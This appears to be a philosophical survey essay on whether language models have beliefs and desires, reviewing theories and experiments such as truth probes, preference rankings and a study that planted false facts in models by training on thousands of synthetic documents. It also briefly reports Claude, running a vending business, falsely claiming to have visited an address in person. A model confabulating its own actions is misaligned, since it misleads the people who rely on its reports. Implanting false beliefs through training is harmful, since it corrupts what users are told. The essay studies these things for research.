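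The argument depends on whether "Marion Starlight" really refers to anyone. A defender of the library view could say that the name refers to Robespierre only for readers who take it that way, just as the salt shaker stood for a car only to the people at the table.

Without relying on any theory of belief, *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) argues that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and plans, as people do. It starts from the observation that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. For example, when asked for the capital of France, ChatGPT says Paris. The paper then argues that anything that reliably answers questions on a subject knows things about it, and that anything that knows things believes them. It adds that answering is an action, that actions require intentions, and that intentions require goals.

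They answer the objection that a chatbot is "just autocomplete" by pointing out that Michael Jordan's being a basketball player doesn't mean he is *just* a basketball player. That is a good reply, but their own argument depends heavily on what "understands" means. If the word describes only how ChatGPT responds, sceptics can accept that ChatGPT understands and still deny that it knows anything. They will reject the claim that it understands if the word has the same meaning as when we apply it to Ana. The step from knowledge to belief is also less secure than it looks, since people in the Wisconsin study were much more willing to say that Kate knew the date than that she believed it.

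### No experience, no original content

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality will ask whether the chatbot has experiences. On the moderate version of their view, all original content comes from conscious experience, so a model without experiences would have no original content, however useful its inner states were for predicting text. This conclusion assumes both that the moderate version is true and that the model has no experiences. The weak version allows that the model could get original content in some other way.

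Chatbots sometimes write that they have feelings, but this is poor evidence that they do. As Grzankowski and colleagues note, a model trained on people's descriptions of their experiences would produce such sentences whether or not it had feelings. Even if a model had some experience, that wouldn't be enough for it to have beliefs about Bergen, because its states would still need the right connection to that experience.

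A model without experiences might still have derived content, depending on how derivation works:

- For Searle, an unconscious state has content only if it could become conscious, so a model that could never be conscious has no beliefs.
- For Mendelovici, thinkers give themselves further contents by means of what they are immediately aware of. A model that is aware of nothing can't do this. Ben can treat its words as being about Bergen, but that gives them content for him and not for the model. It could still have trait-beliefs, which are only dispositions to act as if something were true.
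- Pautz starts from the beliefs that a person's sensory experiences make reasonable. A model with no sensory experience gives his theory nothing to start from.
- Bourget allows people to mean by a word whatever experts mean by it. A chatbot might mean by "arthritis" what doctors mean, but Bourget would have to explain how something without conscious thoughts can defer to anyone.
- For Kriegel, a state has a derived content if an ideal interpreter would ascribe it. The experience can be the interpreter's, so the chatbot could believe that Bergen is rainy.

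Kriegel's verdict on the chatbot is therefore close to Dennett's, although Kriegel thinks that all content comes from consciousness in the end.

Theories of desire also have different implications for chatbots. If wanting to help Ben is a disposition to do what would help him, a chatbot may well want to help him. If it requires taking pleasure in the thought of helping, as Smithies holds, a chatbot without feelings can't want anything. On Schroeder's theory, having a desire means using representations to drive reward learning. Ratings from outside the model drive much of a chatbot's learning, so it isn't obvious that the chatbot's own representations play this role.

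Eliminativists think nothing has beliefs, so chatbots have none, and belief can't be what separates them from people. Eliminativists should also expect better categories to replace "belief" and "desire" in descriptions of machines. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) notes that Patricia and Paul Churchland have stressed how crude the everyday terms are, and he thinks it entirely possible that researchers will need to refine them.

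### The octopus on the telegraph line

Many sceptics say that a system trained only on text can't connect its words to the world. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people on separate islands send each other messages by telegraph, and a very intelligent octopus taps the cable. The octopus learns the patterns in the messages so well that it could pass for one of the islanders. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller think the octopus couldn't understand what a catapult is, because it has only dealt with messages.

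One reply is that text about cats exists because of cats, so a causal chain runs from cats to whatever the model does with the word "cat". The connection can be even less direct. A barometer can represent a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both the storm and the reading. A clever enough octopus might also form hypotheses about what the messages describe, as scientists do about things too small to see. Some models now process pictures as well as text, so the objection doesn't apply to all of them.

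These replies make it plausible that a chatbot's words can refer to things. Putnam can't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still refers to elms because he relies on other people who can. Putnam has seen plenty of trees, though, whereas the octopus would have only other people's words as evidence about anything on land. Goldstein and Levinstein say they have no strong view about what the octopus could represent.

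Other sceptics argue that we don't need beliefs to explain what a chatbot writes, because next-word prediction explains all of it. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that both explanations can be true. Nerve cells explain what Ana does, but most people don't conclude that her beliefs explain nothing. Grzankowski and colleagues add that finishing "2 + 2 =" is both predicting a word and doing arithmetic. The sceptics' explanation also fits any answer the chatbot might have given, so it doesn't help predict the actual one.

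Strange mistakes are better evidence against belief, but people make them too. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon who is about to operate on his injured son says, "That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Chatbots kept giving this answer when someone changed the riddle so that the mother had died. But when people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although the Ark was Noah's. In both cases a familiar question seems to trigger a familiar answer. One such mistake is weak evidence about whether a chatbot or a person can reason, though a long series of them would be stronger evidence.

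### An actor behind the part

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. Ben can then predict it by asking what a helpful assistant would say, just as he can follow a play without thinking that Hamlet exists. This also helps make sense of some of the odder things chatbots write. In an experiment Shevlin describes, Anthropic had a copy of its chatbot Claude run a vending machine business, and Claude claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It makes more sense to treat these statements as part of a role than to think that Claude believed them.

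Shevlin's main objection is that a role usually needs an actor. An angry character sounds angry because a real person intends him to. If nothing in the chatbot has beliefs or intentions, something else must explain why predictions about its character come true. Sceptics can say that the character's consistency comes from the people who wrote the training texts. Shevlin compares this to a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a picture after seeing only a fragment of it, so nobody is the author of the whole. He thinks the comparison suits early models, which drifted between voices, better than later chatbots, which keep to one role while they search the web, take in new information and work with other programs.

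This shows that something in the system must keep track of the task and the conversation. The theories disagree about whether that amounts to having beliefs, so the comparison with acting doesn't settle the question.

### Shallow and deep concepts

Shevlin contrasts "shallow" concepts such as belief with "deep" ones such as nausea and mental imagery, which depend more on how a system works inside. Some people report having no mental images but can still tell whether two pictures show the same object from different angles, a task that most people do with imagery. We say that these people do the task without imagery, rather than with an unusual kind of it, so the concept seems to require a particular internal process.

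People say that aeroplanes fly, although they don't flap their wings, but few would say that submarines swim. If "believe" is like "fly", a chatbot can believe things without working as a brain does. Fodor would disagree, because he thinks beliefs need inner representations with a particular structure. Shevlin replies that the answer may depend on what researchers want to explain. Insects and vertebrates detect light with different kinds of cell, so a biologist who studies vertebrate vision will define vision more narrowly than one who studies it in all animals. Similarly, there might be a broad kind of state that people and chatbots share, and a narrower kind that only people have.

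Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism. They think it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and desires to language models on undemanding accounts of those states, but they urge more caution about consciousness. They argue that even if Fodor's theory leaves out something important about human belief, such as its emotional side, it would still describe a real kind of mental state, which they call "F-belief". If a chatbot has F-beliefs, people can say that it believes things as long as they make clear that they mean F-belief.

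One worry is that this makes the claim trivial, since anyone can redefine a word until it applies. Its proponents reply that the definition of F-belief isn't arbitrary, because it picks out the core of what beliefs do. That is a good reply to the worry, but it won't persuade defenders of phenomenal intentionality, who will ask where an F-belief gets its content and why it should count as mental.

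### Quasi-belief, belief\* and generalised attitudes

Some philosophers prefer to describe chatbots in terms that both sides can accept. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, says that they have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if it can be interpreted, from its behaviour, as believing something, whether or not it really does. Interpretationists think that a quasi-belief of the right sort is a belief, while their opponents think that belief requires something more. Both can agree that the chatbot quasi-believes that Bergen is rainy.

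Chalmers also proposes "generalised propositional attitudes", which include states that people might hesitate to call beliefs or desires. A mouse's inner map of its surroundings is one example. A thermostat may represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal, even if it has no mind. He thinks researchers need to identify whole attitudes in AI systems, not just separate concepts. A system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it is representing "kill humans", that could be its goal or only something it predicts.

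According to Chalmers, Schwitzgebel offers "belief\*", a redesigned version of belief, to avoid questions about consciousness. Schwitzgebel has a particular reason to do this because, on his own theory, a believer is disposed to have certain feelings as well as to act and reason in certain ways. A system without experiences could have only some of these dispositions.

These terms let people who disagree about whether a chatbot has a mind study it together, but they don't settle the disagreement about content. A defender of phenomenal intentionality can accept that a chatbot quasi-believes that Bergen is rainy and still deny that anything in it is about Bergen.

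### Weights and activations

The distinction between standing and occurrent states seems to fit language models well. Chalmers suggests that a network's standing attitudes are in its weights, which stay the same while it is idle, and its occurrent attitudes are in its activations, the temporary activity in the network as it processes a text. The information that Paris is in France would be in the weights all along, and would also affect the activations when somebody asks about Paris.

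As with Ramsey and colleagues' Network A, this doesn't imply that the model has a separate item for each belief. The same weights may contribute to its answers about Paris and about Bergen. Strawson would also deny that the weights have any content, just as he denies that Ana's brain has any while she sleeps.

Grace Helton argues that believers must be able to change their beliefs in response to strong evidence, because they are obliged to do so and nobody is obliged to do what they can't. A chatbot may not meet this requirement, since its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that it can still respond to evidence within a conversation. If Ben says that he is going to Bergen in June instead, its advice may change. They suggest that by Helton's standard a chatbot could have occurrent beliefs but no standing ones, since its weights don't respond to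 what Ben says.

But Ben's change of plan may still affect the chatbot's answer twenty messages later. In a simple chatbot, the information lasts because the model can process the text of the conversation again, somewhat like Otto rereading the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers would have good reason to count the text as part of what stores the belief, in which case the believer would include the text as well as the model.

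### Who the believer would be

The same model may hold thousands of conversations at once, playing a tutor in one and a pirate in another. If anything here has beliefs, it could be the model, something that exists only in one conversation, or the character the model is playing.

Chalmers thinks that people who talk to a chatbot are talking to a virtual entity tied to a thread of memory based on the conversation. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have separate memories at work and at home. On this view, if Ben and Ana each open a conversation with the same chatbot, they are talking to different things.

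Jonathan Birch doubts that anything with a mind lasts through a conversation with a language model. Three successive replies might come from computers in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas, with only the written record connecting them. He concludes that the companion who seems to be there throughout is an illusion.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that Birch is looking for the mind in the wrong place. They argue, on interpretationist grounds, that the believer is the character, which exists in the exchange between the user and one or more models. The character can persist as long as its later states depend in the right way on its earlier ones. In *The Princess Bride*, several men in turn become the Dread Pirate Roberts, and the pirate carries on. Similarly, if Ben tells the character off for being condescending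 and it later apologises, it can be the same character whichever computer produces the apology.

One argument compares chatbots with Wilson, the volleyball that Chuck treats as a friend while alone on an island in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him and each separately predicted Wilson's next action from its "personality", there is no reason to think they would agree, and nothing the ball did could show who was right. Two users of a chatbot, however, can test their predictions against what it writes. This seems a good answer to the claim that users simply imagine the chatbot's character.

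In the other case, Callum and Roberta are playing *Dungeons & Dragons*, and Roberta's character is a ruthless queen. Callum predicts what the queen will do by considering what she wants. But Keeling and Street don't think the queen has a mind, because Roberta's beliefs and her wish to keep the game going explain everything the queen does, as well as what happens when Roberta stops playing. They think a chatbot's character is different because it has no player like Roberta whose beliefs and wishes explain what it does. Several models may contribute to one character. They also cite early evidence that even a fully trained model produces text that makes little psychological sense outside conversations between a user and an assistant.

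They accept some limits. A model told only "You are a pirate" may produce nothing but pirate clichés, which we can predict without attributing a mind to the pirate. If a user tricks the chatbot into a sudden change of personality, a new character may have replaced the old one. A character that a model could play but has never played is only a possible believer.

Representationalists are more likely to attribute beliefs to the model, or a running copy of it, because that is where the representations are. Interpretationists may also have reason to attribute some beliefs to the model rather than the character. Suppose a chatbot plays a medieval monk and says that the Sun goes round the Earth. We can predict the monk's next remark by attributing that belief to him. But if the same model answers correctly whenever someone asks it outside the role, and uses correct astronomy to decide what a monk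 would get wrong, attributing the correct belief to the model explains both sets of answers. By Keeling and Street's own reasoning about Roberta, the monk would then have no mind of his own. This argument applies only if the model's behaviour fits the correct belief consistently enough across many roles and ways of asking.

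## What experiments show about stable beliefs and preferences in language models

According to most theories of belief, a chatbot that believes Bergen is rainy should keep treating Bergen as rainy when a user rewords the question, argues with the answer or asks it to play a medieval monk. Researchers have looked for this stability both inside language models and in what the models write. They have also tested whether the models have stable preferences.

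### Reading a network with a probe

A probe is a small program that researchers train to read one kind of information from a network's activations. To build a truth probe, they run many sentences through a language model, save the activations for each sentence and label them "true" or "false". They train the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone, then test it on new sentences.

The Othello model is the best-known early example. In work published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. Their best probes got about 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, or roughly one per board. Simpler probes did much worse until later that year, when other researchers labelled each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The results of probing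 therefore depend partly on which concepts researchers look for.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To show that a network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its output changes to match, as it did with the Othello model. That result supports the representationalists' claim that a network can build inner representations from text and use them to produce its output. It doesn't show that the model believes anything about the board, and it has no bearing on whether the representations have original content.

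### Four conditions for a truth probe

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that make an inner representation more like a belief the better it meets them:

- Accuracy: what the probe reads should mostly be true, on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: the readings should be logically consistent, cover combinations of claims, and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
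- Uniformity: the same way of reading should work for different subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation when it works out what to write.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell described a probe in 2023 that was accurate on their own sentences, none of which contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested it on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would give. This happened even when they trained the probe on some other negated sentences.

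To see how a probe could fail like this, suppose a model's activations contain just two numbers. The first is positive when the sentence is true, and the second is positive when the names in it belong together.

| Sentence | Truth | Names belong together |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is the capital of Spain | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | +1 |
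| Paris is not the capital of Spain | +1 | −1 |

In the first two rows the numbers always agree, so training a probe on sentences like these doesn't favor either one. If the probe adds them together and classifies positive totals as true, it gets both rows right. For the negated sentences the total is zero, which doesn't show whether the sentence is true.

Azaria and Mitchell's probe therefore meets the accuracy criterion only for sentences like those it was trained on, and it doesn't meet the coherence criterion. It gives little evidence of uniformity, since a probe that fails on negated sentences is hard to trust on a new subject. Its scores can't show use, that is, whether the model relies on the information the probe detects, because the probe reads the activations without changing them.

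Later probes have done better. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark altered the activations their probes had identified, and the model's judgements of true and false changed accordingly, which is evidence that the model uses those activations. But the pattern for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues found two patterns, one that follows truth in general and one that reverses for negated sentences, much as in the table.

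Herrmann and Levinstein point out another problem, which better data may not solve. Researchers have to train probes on settled facts, which are also things that most Westerners believe and that anyone can check online. A probe that detected either of those properties would score as well as one that detected truth. Herrmann and Levinstein think it would be much less helpful to say that a model has beliefs if nothing in it met the four conditions. Representationalists can accept this view, but interpretationists don't have to.

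### Planting false facts

Researchers can also study a model's beliefs by giving it a new one. In *Believe It or Not* (October 2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tried to make models believe 24 false claims. Some concerned events after the models' training data ended. Others were plausible falsehoods about earlier events, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to a rival tour in 2022, or subtle technical errors, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The rest were blatantly false, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

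They tried three methods, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. They put the claim in the prompt, edited particular weights, or trained the model further on about 40,000 documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Another model wrote these documents, which included news articles and textbook passages. They then measured how deeply the model believed the claim in three ways. For the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the tests went roughly like this:

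- For generality, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- For robustness, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.
- For inner representation, they checked whether a truth probe classed the claim as true.

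Editing a model's weights to implant a claim mostly failed. Prompting affected a wide range of answers, but the model often dropped the claim when challenged. Training on documents usually produced something that passed all three tests, typically after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Giving the model more time to think made little difference, and a model trained this way changed its position midway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

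Blatant falsehoods were harder to instil through training. The model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In general, the probability the model assigned to a false claim before training explained around 60 per cent of the variation in how well the training worked.

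The probes gave similar results. An ordinary truth probe tended to classify the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most blatantly false claims. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to find any difference between them. These probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The probes may have detected something other than disbelief. For example, the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe could detect that.

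Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every training document saying that the document was false. This weakened the effect of training on blatantly false claims but made little difference for plausible ones. People responded similarly in the experiments on automatic belief that Porot and Mandelbaum describe. But when Slocum and colleagues trained a model to *pretend* that a claim was true, it stopped treating the claim as true once they removed the instruction. So training can produce either a pretence or something more like a belief, and researchers can distinguish the two by the model's behaviour.

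These results support functionalists who define belief by a fairly broad role, because the planted claim has suitable causes and affects answers on many subjects. The gravity case looks like one of Schwitzgebel's in-between cases, or an example of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's separately stored fragments. The results also count a little against eliminativism, since the researchers added one belief at a time, which Ramsey and colleagues doubted was possible in networks like theirs. But the trained models sometimes brought up the new claim where it was irrelevant, so the addition wasn't clean. A defender of phenomenal intentionality can accept this and still say that the claim about cakes has content only for the people who read it.

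*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026) reports an attempt to get the same depth from a prompt. The researchers trained models on a few hundred documents per fact, with the fact itself in the prompt, so that the models would learn to rely on facts given there. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the models abandoned the facts under repeated objections more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. The result bears on whether the text of a conversation can hold part of a chatbot's beliefs, as Otto's notebook may hold part of his. Clark and Chalmers required Otto to trust his notebook without question, and these models don't seem to rely on their prompts that firmly.

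### Arguing a chatbot out of what it says

People keep some beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla looked for such beliefs in eight models available in October 2025 and eight of their successors in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They tried to persuade each model that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landings were fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5.

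They gave no evidence for these claims, but told the model that friends should trust each other, or argued that it only repeats training data it can't check and so has no right to be sure of anything. If the model conceded part of an argument, they used the concession against it. Every model eventually gave way on some path. The October models usually did so within three to eight turns. The February models often resisted the appeals to friendship and gave way only to sceptical arguments or to criticism of how they were arguing.

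This sounds worse for the models than it is. A model counted as giving way if it suspended judgement in just one of five runs, and Sokol and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They also didn't test people, who may give up a belief in argument but still act on it. A student in a seminar on scepticism may admit that she doesn't know she has hands, but still use them to pack her bag. To tell whether a model had lost a belief, we would need to know what it did next, for example whether it would still plan a flight correctly after agreeing that the Earth is flat.

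A belief can be stable against one kind of pressure and not another, which may explain why Slocum and colleagues' false claims survived a debate when 2 + 2 = 4 didn't. Slocum and colleagues' debates lasted four turns and relied on contradictions between the false claim and other facts, which a model can explain away by inventing more details. Sokol and colleagues challenged the model's grounds for being sure of anything, for up to twenty turns.

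There is less evidence about how rewording a question or changing the model's role affects its answers. Sokol and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jared Moore and others, in which models answered reworded and translated questions fairly consistently on simple factual topics, but less consistently on controversial ones. Sokol and colleagues also report that the February models often held their position when the wording or role changed, but they give no figures. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, a model told to pretend that a claim was true went along with it when answering ordinary questions, but did so much less when also told to scrutinise its own reasoning. This is some reason to think that the chatbot playing a monk keeps its own views about astronomy.

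Dispositionalists should take the failures under pressure seriously, because they show that the models lack some of a believer's usual dispositions. The failures are not yet much evidence for or against representationalism, since a model might still represent the Earth as round while it writes that the Earth is flat, just as a person might say so to end an argument. Sokol and colleagues suggest using probes to check what happens inside a model at the moment it changes its answer.

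### Whether a model's choices form a ranking

In February 2025 Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then tried to explain the choices by giving each outcome an average value, m, and a variance, v, which measures how much that value fluctuates. The probability that a model chooses outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

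P(1 over 2) = Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁ + v₂))

where Φ is the function that turns a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the two averages are 2 and 1, and each variance is 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose outcome 1 about 84 per cent of the time.

This worked better with larger models. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers the first of three outcomes to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of such triples, but the largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted value more than 60 per cent of the time.

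Dennett's test for a real pattern applies well here, because just 1,000 numbers can predict fairly well the choice in any of the 124,750 possible pairs among 500 outcomes. Some of the preferences these numbers describe are unwelcome. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this view if asked directly.

The ranking is partly a product of the method, because Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always picked the first option would be counted as indifferent rather than inconsistent. So the ranking describes a model's average choice, and any single answer may still depend on how the question is presented.

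In *Incoherent Values?* (June 2026), Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar ran a more demanding test. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, steadily increasing whatever made it worth choosing. They had models choose between each version and the same 30 other outcomes. A model that prefers an outcome to a rival should also prefer an improved version to that rival, but on average only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step series contained no reversals. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.1 per cent when allowed to reason first. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97 per cent of the time.

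This test is strict in that a single small dip makes a series fail, but lenient in that a model passes if it chooses the rival every time, however good the other outcome becomes. If the seven results were all different and in random order, only one series in 5,040 would rise at every step. So the models' choices have a great deal of structure, but less than Mazeika and colleagues' results suggest. Ajavi and colleagues propose that each comparison may trigger its own response to how the question is framed. This is a conjecture, because they varied how good the outcomes were but not the wording of the question.

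An interpretationist can accept these reversals, since people's choices are inconsistent too and a rough ranking may still be the best interpretation of the model's choices. Neither study tests whether an outcome attracts the model, in Heathwood's sense, or pleases it.

### Whether the preferences lead to action

If wanting something is a disposition to bring it about, a model should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026). They first worked out each model's ranking of outcomes, which predicted 94.4 per cent of choices they hadn't used to build it. Then they asked the model to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. They told it that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a certain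 outcome, such as saving a thousand people from terminal illness.

Judges compared work done for an outcome the model ranked high with work done for one it ranked near the bottom, without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, because when the researchers simply urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time. The judges preferred work done for a harmful cause over work with no cause attached only 40.5 per cent of the time.

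Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these rankings aren't desires that motivate the models as similar preferences motivate animals. One objection is that, on Stalnaker's definition, an agent's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its desires. A model that doesn't believe the sponsor's offer has no reason to try harder, however much it wants to save lives. The models did poorer work for harmful causes, which suggests that they do respond to an offered outcome, but training against helping harmful projects could produce this whether or not they believed the offer. A fairer experiment would let the model see that its earlier successes had been rewarded.

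Other evidence is mixed. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found in 2026 that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (May 2026) asked models to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes. Preferences inferred from these choices described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) described a way to compare preferences measured with standard economic choice tasks with those inferred from how models play games, by putting both on the same scale.

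If desire is defined by action, it is therefore safer to say that a model wants what it works towards in a particular kind of task than that it wants whatever it ranks highest. This evidence doesn't count against Smithies, who would ask whether the model enjoys the prospect of an outcome. It also doesn't test Schroeder's theory, because it doesn't show which representations drive the model's learning.

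### Belief and acceptance

People sometimes act on a claim they don't believe. Suppose Ana thinks her week in Bergen will probably include a dry day, but she packs as if it will rain every day because she would hate to be caught without a coat. The philosopher Michael Bratman called this attitude acceptance. Unlike a belief, it can change with what is at stake even when the evidence stays the same.

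Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, a draft from May, that current probes can't distinguish believing a claim from merely accepting it. Claims that a model merely accepts could also meet all of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions by being mostly true, fitting with its other claims, appearing across many subjects and guiding what it writes. To find out which attitude Ana has, Ben would change the stakes and see whether she still treats the claim as true, then change the evidence and see whether she responds. Friedman and Duede think researchers should test language models in the same way, across many settings, and use probes alongside these tests. They make a similar point about desire, which we recognise partly from how someone chooses in different circumstances.

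A representationalist could reply that this shows only that probes need better training data. If researchers varied the stakes in the training examples, a probe might learn to separate belief from acceptance. Friedman and Duede say that designing such data would be a research task in itself. Designing it would also support their main point, since researchers would have to use a model's behaviour to decide which examples to label as belief.

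Behavioural evidence also has limits, as Block's lookup table shows. When a chatbot finally writes that the Earth is flat, its words alone don't show whether its belief has changed or it is just going along with the user. Slocum and colleagues come closest to what Friedman and Duede ask for, because they combined probes with a wide range of tasks and challenges, but their main tests didn't vary the stakes. The model that recommends baking a cake at 450°F might recommend a different temperature if a mistake would ruin a thousand cakes, even though its information about baking hadn't changed.
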